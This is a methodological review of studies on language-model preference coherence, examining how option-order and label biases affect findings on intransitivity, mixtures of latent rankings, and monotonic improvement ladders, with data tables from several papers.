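In each of the eight groups, the lower-numbered item always comes first or always comes second. A strong enough position bias hides cycles when the order is fixed this way. If a model has a strong bias and cycles still appear, its answers would probably look even less consistent without the bias.

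A moderate bias can have the opposite effect, making choices form a cycle even though the underlying values are consistent. In the earlier example, the kayak is worth 1, the horse 0.5 and the parrot 0, and coming first adds 0.75. If the listing puts the parrot first, the horse second and the kayak third, the model picks the parrot over the horse, the horse over the kayak, and the kayak over the parrot, each 56 percent of the time. If the items' numbers are unrelated to their values, both listings will contain triples like this. An excess in all eight groups therefore doesn't rule out position bias.

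The pooled result is better evidence on this point. If the position bonus is the same for every pair, the order-averaged probability always rises with the gap in value, so the averages satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do in the example (0.61, 0.61 and 0.71). A constant bonus could therefore explain the excess within each group but not in the pooled answers, while mixing the two orders could explain only the pooled excess. A bonus that varies from pair to pair could explain both, and Yin and colleagues found that position effects do vary with the options.

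The letters used as labels are another possible cause. The study replaces "A" and "B" with two randomly drawn letters, but according to its pseudocode, it draws them once for each pair and keeps them through all eight groups. If a model tends to pick one of the letters, the item with that letter benefits every time, and swapping the order doesn't remove the advantage. If a model valued all 50 items equally but picked its preferred letter 60 percent of the time, this alone would produce an excess of about 0.06, given enough answers per pair. That is larger than most of the figures in the table. The researchers mention that the test could be repeated with the letters held fixed, but they concentrated on wording and order.

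### Several rankings in one model

The study proposes that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$p_{xy} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{k,x}-\theta_{k,y})\right]$$

Here πₖ is the share of answers that follow ranking k, α is how often the model picks an option at random instead of following that ranking, θ is an item's score in the ranking, and σ is the logistic function. The researchers allow up to five rankings. If only one ranking has any weight, this is a Bradley–Terry model with some random answers added.

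To test the mixture, they held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been held out once. The mixture usually predicted the held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is evidence that letters aren't the whole explanation, since randomly assigned letters on one pair give no information about another pair.

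Some of the inconsistency also concentrates on particular items. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but it is 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common fitted ranking and third in two others, which together account for 41 percent of answers. Triples that include Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple. For factual questions like this, the researchers attribute the extra rankings to confusion rather than competing values.

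On moral dilemmas, the most common human ranking, with a weight of 59 percent, favours children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, favours doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had effectively one ranking, which resembled the most common human one (a rank correlation of 0.68). Gemma 3 12B had about two, and neither matched the main human rankings.

However, the mixture leaves much unexplained. Eight combinations of model and task had effectively one ranking under the mixture, yet all eight had excess intransitivity in every group. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest case, with one ranking and an excess of 0.077. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of 4.9 rankings on moral dilemmas, close to the maximum of five. In the researchers' simulations, the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five.

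Fitting the mixture to answers pooled over both orders can also make position bias look like a second ranking. In the earlier model, position decided both comparisons with the horse, and the averages were 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A model would give the same averages if half its answers followed the ranking horse, kayak, parrot and the other half followed kayak, parrot, horse. Only the results for each order separately can distinguish these two models.

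The researchers suggest that a more flexible model could include influences such as order. They acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they found. They claim only that the language models behave as if they had these rankings.

### Stable scores from unstable pairs

Separating the orders changes much less in Denney and DiGiuseppe's replications of political science research. Their main model, JEV, is a commercial system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In one replication, 1,402 survey respondents had explained how interest rates are set, and JEV judged which of two explanations showed more knowledge. It compared each explanation with 20 others chosen at random, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores.

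The scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, as noted earlier, although the swap changed 8.8 percent of the winners. Nearly all the changes came from pairs on which JEV was unsure:

| Probability of JEV's chosen answer | Pairs | Winner changed when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
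| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% |

The chosen answer can have a probability below 0.5 because JEV could also declare a tie. The least certain fifth of the pairs produced 84 percent of the changes. Denney and DiGiuseppe treat one order as primary, so these probabilities presumably come from that order alone. If so, the pattern is better evidence than Mazeika and colleagues' plots that order matters mainly in close calls, because order effects lower Mazeika and colleagues' measure of confidence.

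A rough calculation shows how the scores can be so stable. Each explanation is in 20 comparisons and 8.8 percent of winners change, so about 1.8 of its results change. Some of these changes add a win and others remove one, so its win count typically changes by about 1.3. Win counts range from almost 0 to nearly 20, so changes of this size leave a correlation of about 0.98 between the two sets of counts.

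The correlation is less informative about any one explanation. A change of 1.3 wins out of 20 corresponds to more than 90 places in a ranking of 1,402. A political scientist can ignore this when studying whether knowledge varies with education, but not when judging which of two similar respondents knows more.

Denney and DiGiuseppe also had JEV compare every pair among 80 explanations. Of the 82,160 triads, 639 (0.8 percent) formed a cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity held in only 80.2 percent of the ordered triples they tested. The weaker condition, that the model favours x over z if it favours x over y and y over z, held in 98.4 percent. JEV was much more reliable about which explanation was better than about how much better it was. The 80.2 percent figure isn't adjusted for chance, so it can't be compared directly with the excesses in the previous study.

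These results may not carry over to the preferences in *Utility Engineering*. Judging knowledge of interest rates has a fairly clear standard, and randomly chosen pairs are often easy to judge, whereas Mazeika and colleagues deliberately sampled more closely matched pairs.

### Improving an outcome step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder of seven. After checking the ladders with another model, they kept 100. They then compared all seven versions on each ladder with the same 30 other outcomes.

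The researchers gave the models each comparison ten times in each order, at temperature 0, and pooled the 20 answers into one win rate, so the main test averages over both orders. A ladder passes against a given alternative if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. Across 16 configurations (a model with and without reasoning counts as two), pass rates averaged 59.5 percent and ranged from 10.1 percent for the GLM-4.5 base model to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

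A high pass rate is hard to interpret because a model that always picked the first option would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step and pass every time. Opus passed 80.1 percent of the time, but only 58.0 percent of its win-rate curves rose significantly, so at least 22 percent passed without a clear rise. Those curves could reflect coherent preferences, for example if the alternative was so good that no version on the ladder could beat it, or they could reflect position bias. For many of them, the pooled win rates may not show which.

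The failures are more informative because, if each order has the same number of usable answers, the average win rate can fall only when the win rate falls in at least one order. The share of curves that would pass in both orders therefore can't be higher than the published figure. A constant position bonus can't cause a failure, so the failures are still evidence of inconsistency after averaging.

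Separating the orders would show what kind of failure occurred. The test counts a fall in the win rate from 1 to 0.5 the same as a fall from 1 to 0, although the model may have changed its choice in only one order in the first case and changed it in both in the second.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one, Mini, did best:

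| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 considerably, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Part of the improvement may come from smaller position effects, since *AI Revealed Preferences* found weaker position biases in models that reason. Ajayi and colleagues could check this by calculating the pass rate separately for each order.

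The researchers did score the orders separately in a simpler test, which compared two versions from the same ladder. GPT-5.4 with reasoning chose the better version in 99.4 percent of its answers, and Ministral 3B, the weakest model tested, did so in 90.8 percent. If a model's choice depends on order, the pair gives one right and one wrong answer, so this can have happened in at most 1.2 percent of pairs for GPT-5.4 and 18.4 percent for Ministral. The pairs were easy because the researchers had discarded ladders that GPT-5.5 could not rank reliably.

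Together, the two tests come close to the sweetening test that would help explain GPT-4o's answers about the car and the money. The simpler test confirms that a model treats each step on a ladder as an improvement. The comparisons with other outcomes could then show for how many steps in a row the model's choice depends on the option order. If order effects only break exact ties, this should happen for at most one step on a ladder against a given alternative. Several in a row would point to a position bonus or a preferential gap. Ajayi and colleagues kept the responses from both orders for the models that reasoned, so they could count these steps without asking new questions.

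### Which claims have been tested by order

Mazeika and colleagues say in the NeurIPS version of their paper that their code and data are public. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of those data that keeps the two orders apart. Other studies have tested some of the same claims on different questions:

| Claim in *Utility Engineering* | Tested with order separated? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
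| More capable models have stronger preferences | Yes, on new questions and tasks | *AI Revealed Preferences* estimates preference strength with a position term |
| More capable models have fewer cycles | Only in part | *AI Revealed Preferences* repeats the test without the most position-biased models |
| A single utility function fits a model's choices | Not on the original outcomes | *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* finds excess intransitivity in each order on four other tasks |
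| Fitted utilities predict held-out choices | No | *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* and *How AI Systems Think About Education* pool the orders |
| Models value lives in different countries unequally | No | Khan and colleagues add a neutral answer but do not compare the orders |
| Models value gambles at their expected utility | No | None |

The paper's findings on political values, attitudes to delayed rewards, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction have not been tested separately for each option order either. Arctotherium calculated new exchange rates with a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. It would be useful to check these by calculating each rate once from each order, as Reusens and colleagues did with hotel rooms.

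Mazeika and colleagues collected enough answers to test for cycles in each order separately. If they had chosen their 8,965 pairs at random, about 7,700 triads would have answers for all three pairs. Their sampling method changes that number, but it should still be in the thousands. With only ten answers per pair in each order, many cycles would arise by chance, so the analysis would need a simulated baseline like the one Chawla, Thompson and Young used.
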